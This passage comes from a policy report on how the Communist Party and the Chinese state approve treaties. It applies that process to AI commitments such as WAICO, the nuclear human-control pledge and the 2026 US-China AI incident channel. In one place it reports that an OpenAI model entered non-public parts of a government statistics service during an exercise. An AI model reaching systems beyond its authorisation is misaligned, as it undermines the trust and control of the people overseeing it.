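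State law increasingly imposes the same duty. Article 3 of the October 2023 draft revision of the State Council's organic law requires the cabinet to "resolutely" carry out the Party centre's decisions and plans. The National People's Congress adopted the revised law in March 2024. A premier who held up a treaty that the Party centre had approved would therefore breach Party discipline and also have a weak case under state law.

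The legislature accepts a similar obligation. In the work report that Zhao Leji presented in March 2026, the NPC Standing Committee described the legislature as first of all a "political organ" that upholds the Party's leadership, and promised to carry out the Party centre's decisions fully. The committee also has its own Party group. In the report's chapter on foreign exchanges, the committee called carrying out what Xi agrees with other heads of state the "primary task". That chapter is about visits and parliamentary dialogues, but members would find it awkward to vote down a treaty that Xi had personally agreed.

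The committee's lawmaking plan also requires members and staff to report major problems in legislation to the Party centre, promptly and through the proper procedure. If the same practice applies to treaties, they would report serious objections privately to the Party centre before a treaty came to a vote. Outsiders would see at most a postponed agenda item.

Some members of the Standing Committee belong to no party or to one of China's eight minor parties, which accept the Communist Party's leadership. Party discipline does not formally prevent these members from voting no, but they are too few to defeat anything alone.

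### Legal review, signature and the return to the State Council

Before anyone signs, the legal staff of the departments concerned review the text. If they find a conflict with Chinese law or with treaties already in force, they consult the Ministry of Justice, which can then demand changes while the other side can still accept them.

Officials also check treaties against the constitution. In an opinion on the draft Law on Foreign Relations, the legislature's constitutional staff called this check an important part of treaty-making. They reported that China had joined more than 500 international conventions and concluded more than 20,000 bilateral treaties, and that nobody had yet found one in breach of the constitution. The opinion gives no example of a treaty that the check altered or stopped, so this record could mean that drafters remove problems early or that reviewers do not look very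 hard.

Hong Kong and Macao have a limited say. The Foreign Ministry asks their governments for comments on multilateral treaties, with some exceptions. For treaties on diplomacy and defence, the State Council only notifies them that the treaty will apply, according to China Justice Observer.

Signature is usually the first step with a publicly known date. The Foreign Ministry, alone or with another department, then sends the treaty to the State Council for a second examination. The State Council can no longer change the wording without reopening talks, but it decides when to send the treaty to the NPC Standing Committee, and the 1990 law sets no deadline for doing so.

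The 1990 law lists six categories of treaty that need ratification, one of which is a catch-all, and the 2022 regulations specify ten. The 1990 list includes treaties on extradition and legal assistance. The State Council approves some other agreements itself, with a document signed by the premier or the foreign minister. The most routine agreements need no approval after signature, and the responsible department only files or registers the text.

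### The legislature's vote and the president's act

The NPC Standing Committee can approve the treaty, decline to approve it, or postpone the decision. If the treaty is multilateral and permits reservations, the committee can also attach one, which excludes or modifies a provision for China. It cannot rewrite a bilateral treaty, because the other government would have to agree to every change.

In the year to March 2026 the committee approved nine treaties and important agreements. Most were about legal cooperation, including an extradition treaty with Serbia and a treaty with Ethiopia on transferring prisoners. The multilateral ones included the convention founding the International Organization for Mediation, an agreement on marine life in the high seas, and amendments to the Minamata Convention on mercury. In the same period the committee passed six new laws, each after three readings.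 The 1990 law does not set a required number of readings for treaties.

Once the committee has approved a treaty, the president signs the instrument of ratification and the foreign minister countersigns it. For a bilateral treaty, the Foreign Ministry exchanges instruments with the other side. For a multilateral one, it deposits China's instrument with the state or organisation that keeps the treaty. These steps are the easiest for outsiders to verify, because another party holds China's instrument.

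The text of a treaty is sometimes harder to find. China opened a free public database of treaties on 1 January 2019, but the database holds only some of them, according to the Chinese government's *Strengthening and promoting the international treaty framework*, a submission to the United Nations.

### Is ratification a formality?

If legislators had real independence, we would expect them to have delayed, qualified or opposed some treaties. There are examples of delays and reservations, but they are weak evidence of independence.

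The longest delays concern two treaties from the 1990s. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998, but has ratified neither. The government submitted the test-ban treaty to the legislature after signing it. There is no sign that legislators resisted the leadership in either case. The United States has not ratified the test-ban treaty, which gives China a reason to wait, and the covenant would require changes to the criminal justice system that only the Party centre could approve. Leaving ratification pending helps the leadership because China can stay outside a treaty without rejecting it.

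Reservations are common, but they follow government policy. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *中国参加国际公约情况一览表(1875-2003)* (2003), a table of the conventions China had joined, records a reservation to Article 28(1) of the Paris Convention on industrial property, which China joined in 1984. Article 28(1) lets one member take another to the International Court of Justice. China has refused similar clauses in many other treaties, and a position that consistent comes from the government, whichever body formally adopts it.

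Open dissent is rarer. In April 1999 the Standing Committee rejected an amendment to the highway law that would have replaced road fees with a fuel tax. The bill got 77 votes, one short of the required majority of the full membership, a rule under which abstentions and absences in effect count as votes against. It passed six months later. The committee can therefore defeat a government bill, but this was a domestic tax measure from well before Xi took power, and the committee is not known to have rejected a treaty.

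The strongest evidence that ratification is a formality comes from China's entry to the World Trade Organization. The Standing Committee approved membership in August 2000, more than a year before negotiators finished the terms. It authorised the State Council to complete the talks and the president to ratify the result. Legislators thus consented to one of the most far-reaching treaties China has ever joined before all the concessions had been agreed.

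On this record, once the leadership has decided to hold the vote, the result is a formality. Ratification still has full legal effect, and its timing can be a political choice, but the Party centre makes that choice.

Legislators may have more influence on the laws that put a treaty into practice than on the treaty itself. Ji notes in *China and Global Environmental Governance* that China has no systematic law on how an approved treaty takes effect at home. The Civil Procedure Law gives treaties priority over its own provisions, except where China has made a reservation. For trade rules and the law of the sea, China instead passes specific domestic laws. These laws go through committees and readings, where members and ministries can argue over details not settled by the vote on the treaty.

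### A hypothetical treaty on computing power

Suppose China and the United States tried to negotiate a treaty capping the computing power anyone may use to train a single AI model, with inspections of large data centres. The roles below are inferences from what each body already does.

| Body | Why it would be involved | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry | Leads the talks and helps write the draft | Cannot order other ministries to reveal how much computing power they oversee |
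| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans data centres and other infrastructure | A cap could conflict with its targets for growth |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Oversees the computing and telecoms industries | How to count chips and calculations |
| Ministry of Commerce | Handles export controls and trade with the United States | May want American chip controls eased in return |
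| Cyberspace Administration | Regulates AI services and serves as the office of a Party commission | Who enforces the cap on companies |
| Ministry of State Security | Handles counter-espionage | Foreign inspectors inside data centres |
| Central Military Commission | Controls military computing | Secrecy, and whether the cap covers the armed forces |

The treaty would easily meet the threshold for a report to the Party centre. The government's May 2025 white paper on national security lists keeping "emerging fields" secure among its tasks, and has a section on strengthening the Party's absolute leadership over security work. The file would probably go through the Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, and the Central National Security Commission would have a strong claim to see it too. The Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body created in 2023, would want a say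 because a cap would limit China's technological progress. No published rule specifies which of the three would prepare the recommendation.

The proposal could stall before it became a draft, because the Foreign Ministry would need technical help from ministries that stand to lose from a cap. Those ministries could cause delays by disputing how to measure computing power. If Xi publicly backed the idea, they would immediately turn to working out the details of a decision already made, and would compete over exemptions instead of over whether to have a treaty.

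Military computing would be harder to settle. American negotiators would presumably insist that the cap cover it, since otherwise either side could train its largest models on military machines. But the Central Military Commission is not part of the State Council, so the premier cannot order it to disclose anything or accept inspectors. Xi, who chairs the commission, is the only official with clear authority over both bodies.

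Ministry lawyers would have to check the draft's inspection provisions against the State Secrets Law and China's rules on data, and would probably find conflicts to take to the Justice Ministry. A conflict with Chinese law would also mean the treaty needed ratification, even if the two governments had hoped to avoid a vote. A looser arrangement between two departments might not need the legislature's approval, but a matter this important would still have to go to the State Council and the Party.

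Every large concession during the talks would be slow. If the Americans asked for a lower cap or more intrusive inspections, the Chinese delegation would have to send the revised draft back to the State Council, and almost certainly to the Party centre. A delegation that had bargained hard at home for its first draft might prefer to refuse the change.

The treaty could still fail after it was signed. The US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and Beijing could delay its own ratification until the Senate had acted. The treaty could then remain signed but unratified by both countries, as the test-ban treaty has for decades. It is least likely to fail by being voted down in the NPC Standing Committee. Beijing could in principle apply the treaty to data centres in Hong Kong if it classed the treaty as a matter of diplomacy or defence.

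American negotiators could watch for several signs of the Party's position. Military officers in the Chinese delegation would suggest that the Central Military Commission was at least engaged, and a public endorsement by Xi would be stronger evidence than encouraging remarks from diplomats. The legislature's 2026 plan lists legislation on the "healthy development" of AI only among the topics for research and drafting, with no date for a vote. If a bill on computing power were added to the list for deliberation, it could be an early public sign that the Party centre had reached a decision.

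## AI commitments made so far

So far, China has ratified one AI treaty, which founds an international organisation, and made several non-binding pledges on AI, including two that Xi agreed with American presidents. It has accepted nothing on AI as demanding as a cap on computing power. A more demanding agreement would have to go through the same Party system that produced these commitments.

### Party bodies with a say over AI

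Three Party commissions have a direct interest in AI, though each also has many other responsibilities. The Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023 to set research strategy, choose major national projects and coordinate civilian and military research. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier on the Politburo Standing Committee, became its director, and the Ministry of Science and Technology handles its administrative work. The commission exists largely to make China less dependent on foreign technology.

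The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs, deals more directly with the companies through the Cyberspace Administration, which serves as its office. In 2023 the administration and six other agencies issued rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). A company whose service could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. The assessment covers political content as much as safety, but it gives the administration more practical knowledge of Chinese models than any other Party body is likely to have.

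The Central Military Commission controls the armed forces' own AI. China's record on military AI is mixed. In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, China backed a non-binding call for responsible military use of AI. In September 2024, at the follow-up conference in Seoul, it declined to endorse a more detailed text, which included a passage on human control of nuclear weapons.

The Politburo has also held two study sessions on AI, one in October 2018 with a lecture by the scientist Gao Wen and one in April 2025 with a lecture by Zheng Nanning. Officials learned from the second session that the whole leadership now regarded AI as its responsibility.

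Xi chairs the cyberspace and military commissions and outranks Ding, so he would settle any dispute among these bodies over an AI agreement. The number of bodies involved therefore matters less once Xi has taken a position, as he had on WAICO well before anyone signed the agreement.

### WAICO, from proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, and Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that autumn. According to China Daily, the Foreign Ministry presented the idea as a response to the hopes of developing countries. Its stated purpose was to spread the benefits of AI and narrow the gap between countries that have the technology and those that don't.

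A year after the proposal, 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. Xinhua reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson later said the signatories came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, which would exclude the United States.

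Xi spoke about the organisation the next day, at the opening of the 2026 conference. He had never attended the event before, according to Central News Agency's *習近平籲構建AI治理體系* (2026), a report from Taiwan. Analysts quoted there took his presence as a sign that Beijing had made AI part of its multilateral diplomacy and wanted to lead in writing the rules. Xi called WAICO an important milestone in the history of AI, and added some pledges of China's own. As China Central Television (CCTV) listed them, they were:

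- 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years
- AI application centres for six groupings of states, among them the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations
- help for 30 countries in using a Chinese weather-warning system called Mazu

These pledges cost China money and staff time but don't restrict it.

Nine more countries joined after the ceremony, bringing the number of founding members to 38. On 6 November the NPC Standing Committee approved the agreement, before any other member had ratified it. The operative part of the committee's decision is one sentence approving the agreement that a representative of the Chinese government signed in Shanghai on 16 July. The committee attached no reservation and did not explain in the decision why this agreement needed a vote, when the State Council can approve some agreements by itself.

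Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was still discussing preparations at a briefing. He promised that China would help get WAICO running, with a focus on "practical cooperation" and training for developing countries, Xinhua reported. So China had finished its own formalities before the organisation was fully running.

### What the WAICO agreement asks of China

The published summaries cover WAICO's purposes in some detail but contain almost nothing about its members' duties. WAICO is to be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It will follow the purposes of the UN Charter and the principle of "extensive consultation", a stock phrase in Chinese diplomacy meaning that all members help make decisions. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. Neither Xinhua's summary nor China Daily's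 mentions limits on the models members may build, inspections of their laboratories, or penalties.

A founding agreement normally imposes duties on its members, such as paying contributions, attending meetings and granting the staff legal immunities. As host, China would also expect to provide offices. China's government proposed the organisation and wanted it in Shanghai, so it has reason to see these duties as part of the benefit.

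The news summaries also omit when the treaty enters into force and how a member can leave, which determine how firmly it binds. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties partly covers these points. Under the Convention, a treaty enters into force as its text provides or, if it has no such provision, once every negotiating state has agreed to be bound. Until then, a state that has ratified must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless entry into force is unduly delayed. China has therefore had at least this limited duty since it ratified.

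A member may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. In practice, the host is the member least likely to leave, because it would be abandoning an organisation on its own territory.

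WAICO may gain powers over time, as international organisations often do, and an agreement on common technical standards or testing might be easier to reach among 38 governments that already meet regularly. But any new duty would need the members' consent, including China's, and would apply only to members. Beijing's main question about restraint is whether American developers would accept the same limits, and WAICO can't settle that while the United States remains outside it.

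### When the Party probably decided

The legislature's decision mentions no Party body, as is normal. Xinhua's report of the signing identified Wang as both a Politburo member and foreign minister, but official media routinely give both titles, so the Politburo title is not evidence of a Party decision.

The Party's rules reserve major national policies for the Central Committee, so Li could hardly have proposed a new world organisation, with China as its founder, on 26 July 2025 unless the Party centre had already agreed to the idea in principle. The centre probably decided again before July 2026, when there was a finished text to consider. The second decision may have been small, since by then both Li and Xi had backed the organisation in public and refusing to sign would have embarrassed them.

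If this is right, the legislature voted more than 15 months after the decision that mattered. A foreign government that wanted to influence China's position on WAICO would have had to do so before Li's speech or during the negotiations on the text, because it would have been too late once the agreement appeared on the legislature's agenda.

### The 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons

Xi and Biden agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That understanding is the most specific pledge China has made about a use of AI. They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments reported the understanding, but the two presidents did not sign a joint document.

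In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States committed to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

China's pledge is narrower than the American one because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not mention the sensors that detect an attack, the software that judges whether a warning is real, or the systems that recommend targets. An AI system that wrongly reported incoming missiles could mislead a human who had full control of the launch. Two months earlier in Seoul, China had declined to endorse a broader text that called for human involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. China may have had other objections to that text, but the difference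 in wording is consistent with a leadership willing to promise human control over the final decision and reluctant to discuss the systems that inform it.

China probably gave up little by making the pledge. Xi leads both the Party and the armed forces, and because the system is built on his personal authority, he has no obvious reason to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The pledge also required very little procedure, because Xi could commit the armed forces himself. Neither side gained a right to verify the other's compliance, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pledge changed anything in China's nuclear forces.

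Xi next reached an agreement on AI with an American president in September 2026. China's published list of results does not repeat the pledge, and it mentions nuclear weapons only in connection with Iran. The omission does not cancel the 2024 understanding, which had no end date. But Biden has left office, and the understanding has no separate text that would keep it on the agenda.

### The 2026 AI dialogue and incident channel

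American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included some of their most senior technology officials. A diplomat, the Foreign Ministry's director for North America, led the Chinese team, which included officials from the technology and planning ministries, the Cyberspace Administration and the Party's foreign affairs office. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, inferred from this staffing that Washington saw the talks as a professional exchange about AI safety. Beijing seemed to treat them mainly as part of managing relations with the United States, as it had treated talks on climate change.

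No second round followed for two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called the gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue.

The two governments next discussed AI during economic talks in New York on 20 September, when Vice Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the meeting, Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Beijing had not answered by the following day. The US left its chip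 export controls out of the proposal, which removed China's most obvious reason to bargain over it.

By the end of Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, China and the United States had agreed to create an AI dialogue and an incident channel. China's account is item seven in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and the American account is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages together, and they match almost word for word.

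| Point | Chinese readout | American readout |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
| Status | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it | The two countries "established" it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
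| Channel | They agree to establish one "for AI incidents" | They agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" |

Such close wording suggests that officials negotiated the text before each government published it. The two versions differ mainly in what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had proposed replacing it with "super intelligence". AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026) reported that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese ministry responded in a separate statement that it valued Washington's use of the term, but did not adopt it. A month later, Wang Yi was still using the term "AI".

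The two names could lead to a dispute later. If "super intelligence" is just another name for AI, both governments have promised the same thing. But many people use the term for systems far more capable than humans, and an American official who read it that way could argue that the agreement did not cover an incident involving a less capable system.

The Chinese list also words its trade and AI items differently. In the trade item, "the two heads of state" endorse what their negotiators have agreed and "give instructions that they be implemented". In the AI item, "the two sides" agree to establish a dialogue and a channel, with no mention of instructions. An instruction from Xi sets off reporting and follow-up inside the Party, so the difference may be more than stylistic. A simpler explanation is that the trade deal already had details to carry out and the AI agreement did not.

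### What exists so far, and who runs it

The agreement left nearly all practical details for later. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described China's one-page statement as light on detail. On 10 November, Bessent was still describing the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had disclosed who would staff the channel, what kind of incident would call for a warning, or how the recipient should respond. They also had not announced a date for the November talks. On 24 November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next round as due that month, in a caption to Abiri's commentary on what the talks should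 cover, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

Nor has China named the body that will run its end of the channel. There are three plausible candidates:

- **He Lifeng's economic team.** It held the September talks with Bessent, who speaks for the American side on the channel. China's commerce ministry counted the New York meeting as the two sides' first dialogue on AI, which would explain why both readouts refer to the "next" exchange.
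- **The Foreign Ministry.** It led the Geneva talks in 2024, and Wang Yi also heads the Party's foreign affairs office. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) shows him discussing the subject with American visitors in October.
- **The Cyberspace Administration.** It knows the Chinese companies and models best, but it has had no visible part in the 2026 talks.

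Of the three, He Lifeng's team is the most likely to run the dialogue, because it already does. An emergency channel needs someone who can learn of an incident quickly and has permission to tell Washington, and it isn't clear that any of the three meets both conditions. Officials at the Cyberspace Administration might hear first, but warning the United States is diplomacy, which the Party centre reserves for itself, and a warning might also reveal state secrets. Party rules let officials act first in an emergency, but an official who told Washington that a Chinese model had gone out of control would be taking a large personal risk unless Xi had approved such warnings in advance.

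It is also unclear which channel the two sides would use if an incident involved a military AI system. The Chinese list puts a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the armed forces in a separate paragraph, after the eight items. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

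The two governments also seem to want somewhat different things from the talks. Bessent listed checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, neither of which appears in China's published summary. The Chinese agenda comes from a less official source, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to state television. The account cited a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very short in September and that the specifics would have to wait for November.

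It set out three possible topics for November. The first was a shared classification of risks, so that both sides would mean the same thing by a major risk or a serious loss of control. The second was rules for warnings, including which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report. The third was a wider discussion of AI governance in which China took a full part and more countries had a voice. This third topic resembles China's case for WAICO.

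An early result is most likely on warnings, where the agendas overlap. But an example in the EconoTimes article shows how hard it would be to set a threshold for them. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise, and OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. One government might consider that a serious loss of control, while the other might consider it a minor security failure that did not concern Beijing.

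### How Party texts describe the risk

The Party's language on AI risk has become stronger since 2023. In April that year, the Politburo called for the development of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do) and said officials should pay attention to preventing risks. In July 2024, a full meeting of the Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. At the Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi spoke of risks China had never faced before and asked for laws, ethical rules, early warnings and emergency plans.

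In July 2026 Xi called on countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. In October Wang Yi described this as a joint responsibility of China and the United States. The phrase "human control" echoes the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons but covers all AI, and no official has defined it. It could mean that a person must be able to shut a system down, or that a person must approve its important decisions. Chinese officials have long asked for technology to be "safe and controllable", often meaning controllable by the state.

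Xi attached a condition to his call, urging countries in the same passage to oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above another's. That is a standard Chinese complaint about American chip controls. Beijing may therefore want those controls eased before it accepts limits of its own, although the incident channel went ahead without any such concession.

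He also encouraged countries to share AI through open source. Chinese companies make most of the best models that anyone can download. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), no government can recall them, and anyone with enough computing power can remove the model's safeguards. CCTV's long account of the speech does not explain how open release fits with permanent human control. If Chinese leaders took the risk of losing control as literally as their words suggest, they would have to reconsider open release of the strongest models among the first of their practices.

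In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

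The *Qiushi* essay is good evidence that a Chinese official or scholar may now safely argue that AI could endanger humanity, because the journal answers to the Central Committee and its editors would not print such a claim carelessly. But the essay is not a decision, and officials have no duty to act on it as they would on an instruction from Xi. Ministries that want stricter rules can now quote it, much as rival agencies once quoted different halves of Xi's instructions on the disputed islands.

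China used much milder language with the governments it invited to Shanghai. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting* (Beijing Review, 2026), which China issued as host in July, lists ethics, data security and regulation in its introduction as problems that advancing AI raises, but not models escaping control. The statement's first numbered points cover innovation, the use of AI across the economy, open source and data. This emphasis suited the roughly 80 countries and international organisations that sent representatives, many of which were more worried about missing out on AI than about losing control of it.

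The texts alone don't show whether China's leaders are growing more afraid and therefore readier to accept limits. Together they could be read that way, but a sceptic would answer that warnings require no sacrifice and make China look responsible, and that the same leaders are pushing AI into every industry. A decision that set back a Chinese developer would be better evidence that they are willing to accept limits.

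### The costly commitment that China has not yet faced

No commitment described here would make a Chinese company delay a model, shrink it or keep it private. The nuclear pledge concerns a decision that Xi would want to keep control of anyway, and the incident channel, if it opens, would only require China to talk. WAICO comes closest to a test of the Party system because it went through every stage from proposal to ratification, but no ministry or company is known to have stood to lose from it.

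Rules on what developers must do before they release a system would be a harder test. Abiri proposed them as the next subject for the two governments, and Bessent's agenda also suggests they could come next. China might easily accept part of this, because its companies already go through a security assessment before offering many services to the public. But a promise to keep testing models at home by its own methods would change little.

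Further commitments would quickly become harder to make. If the tests had to look for dangerous abilities as well as forbidden content, companies would need new methods and more time. If China had to share the results, the Ministry of State Security would have reason to object, and if a failed test had to stop a release, so would the companies and the officials responsible for growth. Xi would have to show whether he was willing to overrule them the first time a Chinese model failed such a test.

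## How quickly China can commit

If Xi decided to accept limits on Chinese AI developers, the formal steps that followed would probably take a few months, but reaching that decision could take much longer. Outsiders can rarely tell how long the Party centre takes to decide on a serious proposal, but they can calculate how long ratification takes if they have the dates of signature and of the state's formal approval.

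Li Qiang publicly proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, according to *Premier Li Qiang* (2025), a report published that day by CGTN, Chinese state television's international channel. Governments signed the agreement 355 days later, and China took another 113 days to ratify it. The Party centre had probably approved the idea before Li spoke, so the most important part of China's decision came before the 355 days began. Those days mostly measure how long China needed to recruit other countries and agree on a text with them.

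### From signature to ratification

The table covers five agreements that China has approved and two that it signed in the 1990s but had not ratified by early December 2026.

| Agreement | China signed | Formal approval | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on the International Organization for Mediation | 30 May 2025 | 27 June 2025, NPC Standing Committee | 28 days |
| Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), an Asia-Pacific trade agreement | 15 November 2020 | 10 February 2021, State Council | 87 days |
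| WAICO agreement | 16 July 2026 | 6 November 2026, NPC Standing Committee | 113 days |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 22 April 2016 | 3 September 2016, NPC Standing Committee | 134 days |
| High Seas Treaty on marine life | 20 September 2023 | 28 October 2025, NPC Standing Committee | 769 days |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 24 September 1996 | None | Over 30 years so far |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | 5 October 1998 | None | Over 28 years so far |

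The RCEP figure measures something slightly different from the others, because the State Council approved that agreement by itself. The State Council's *Instrument of Approval* (2021), which Wang Yi signed as foreign minister, is dated 10 February. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which keeps the agreement, stamped it as received on 15 April. The interval is 151 days, counted to the day of receipt.

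The legislature's calendar limits how quickly the rest can happen. The NPC Standing Committee normally meets every two months, so a treaty signed just after a session can wait that long even if nobody objects. The mediation convention avoided a long wait, through either luck or planning. According to NPC Observer, it was on the proposed agenda 17 days after signature, for a session that opened eight days later. The WAICO agreement probably missed at least one regular session before Xinhua reported the vote in November.

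### Why some treaties take weeks and others decades

China ratified fastest where it had designed the treaty itself. It led the creation of the International Organization for Mediation and hosts it in Hong Kong. The organisation helps settle international disputes, but only when every party agrees to use it, and members can exclude whole subjects, such as territorial sovereignty. Ratifying therefore exposed China to very little risk. China's ratification also had an immediate effect, because the convention needed only three ratifications to enter into force. It did so on 29 August 2025 for China, Nicaragua and Venezuela, according to the International Organization for Mediation (2025).

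China timed its ratification of the Paris Agreement to a summit. The Indian newspaper Business Standard reported that Vice Premier Zhang Gaoli, who signed the agreement in New York, announced that China would ratify it before the G20 summit of large economies. China was hosting that summit in Hangzhou in September 2016. Xinhua's *China's legislature ratifies Paris agreement* (2016) dates the vote to 3 September. Xi and President Barack Obama handed over their countries' ratification documents in Hangzhou the same day, according to *China, US ratify Paris Agreement in big step towards entry into force*, a report from the energy organisation SEforALL. The 134 days between signing and ratification therefore reflect the date of the summit more than the time officials needed.

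The High Seas Treaty took almost six times as long, although China had taken part in the talks throughout and signed on the first possible day (CGTN, 2025). One likely reason is that the treaty was harder to prepare for because it places heavier obligations on its members. They must assess the environmental impact of activities in international waters, which concerns agencies for fishing, shipping and mining. China also issued declarations on the treaty's scope, according to Caixin Global's *China Ratifies U.N. High Seas Treaty* (2025). Another possible reason is the lack of a deadline until September 2025, when the treaty received its sixtieth ratification and a date for entry into force, 17 January 2026. China's legislature voted the next month.

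The test ban treaty faces a different obstacle because it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them, including the United States, have not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), so China's ratification alone would not bring it into force. According to the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026), an Indian think tank, China wanted on-site inspections to require approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, or 34 votes. The final text requires 30. China also opposed letting states use their own intelligence to justify an inspection, because the United States and Russia had far better satellites and sensors. Yet it signed the treaty on the first day, as the head of the test-ban organisation recalled in Global Times (2025).

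China got much of the benefit of the covenant on civil and political rights from signing alone. Human Rights Watch (1998) complained that the promise to sign had "bought international silence" about China's human rights record. Britain had led the European Union in dropping criticism of China at the UN in exchange for that promise, and the Clinton administration had also abandoned its effort there. In 2004 China announced a working group to study and promote ratification. The CECC, a US government commission that monitors China, suggested in *China Announces Formation of "Working Group" on Ratification of the ICCPR* (2004) that the announcement was meant to help persuade the EU to lift its arms embargo. The legal scholar Lewis argued in *Why China Should Unsign the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (2020) that other governments should stop urging China to ratify and ask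 it to withdraw its signature.

China can also join a treaty without signing it first, so the table would leave out the Arms Trade Treaty. China abstained when the UN adopted that treaty in 2013. In April 2019 President Trump said the United States would pull out, and five months later Beijing announced that it had begun the legal process of joining. Wendy Wu reported in *China votes to join Arms Trade Treaty* that the legislature voted to join in June 2020. China had shown no hurry to join for six years, but the vote came about nine months after Beijing's announcement.

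China tends to finish quickly when it wants the treaty, a public event sets a deadline, and ministries have little to change at home. It tends to be slow when a treaty would restrict the state or when a rival has not accepted the same duty. But the seven treaties in the table were hand-picked, partly because they are famous. The median for the five completed cases is 113 days, or 134 if we count the two pending treaties as longer than all the others. Neither number is an estimate for Chinese treaties in general. A proper estimate would need every treaty submitted to the legislature over a decade or more, including routine ones on extradition, and would still leave out the treaties China never signed because the Party centre had rejected them.

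### The 1999 talks on joining the World Trade Organization

Outsiders can learn how long China took to make a decision only when participants talk about it afterwards. China's 1999 negotiations with the United States over joining the World Trade Organization (WTO) are unusually well documented. American negotiators have described them many times, and *The Politics of China's Accession to the World Trade Organization*, a later book, draws on interviews with Chinese officials who helped make the policy.

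By April 1999, China had been trying to join the WTO and its predecessor for 13 years. Premier Zhu Rongji went to Washington that month expecting to close a deal, and made an offer that *China and the WTO* (Fewsmith, 1999) called unprecedentedly forthcoming. President Clinton turned it down, so the US caused the first delay that year. On 7 May, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo, and China froze all its WTO negotiations.

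Fewsmith argued that these events moved the question out of ordinary bargaining among ministries and into a struggle among the leaders. Zhu took most of the public criticism, but opponents also accused Jiang Zemin, the general secretary, of "selling out the country". The journalist O'Neill wrote that Zhu offered to resign in July and Jiang refused. No Chinese trade official could have closed a deal during that struggle, however good its terms.

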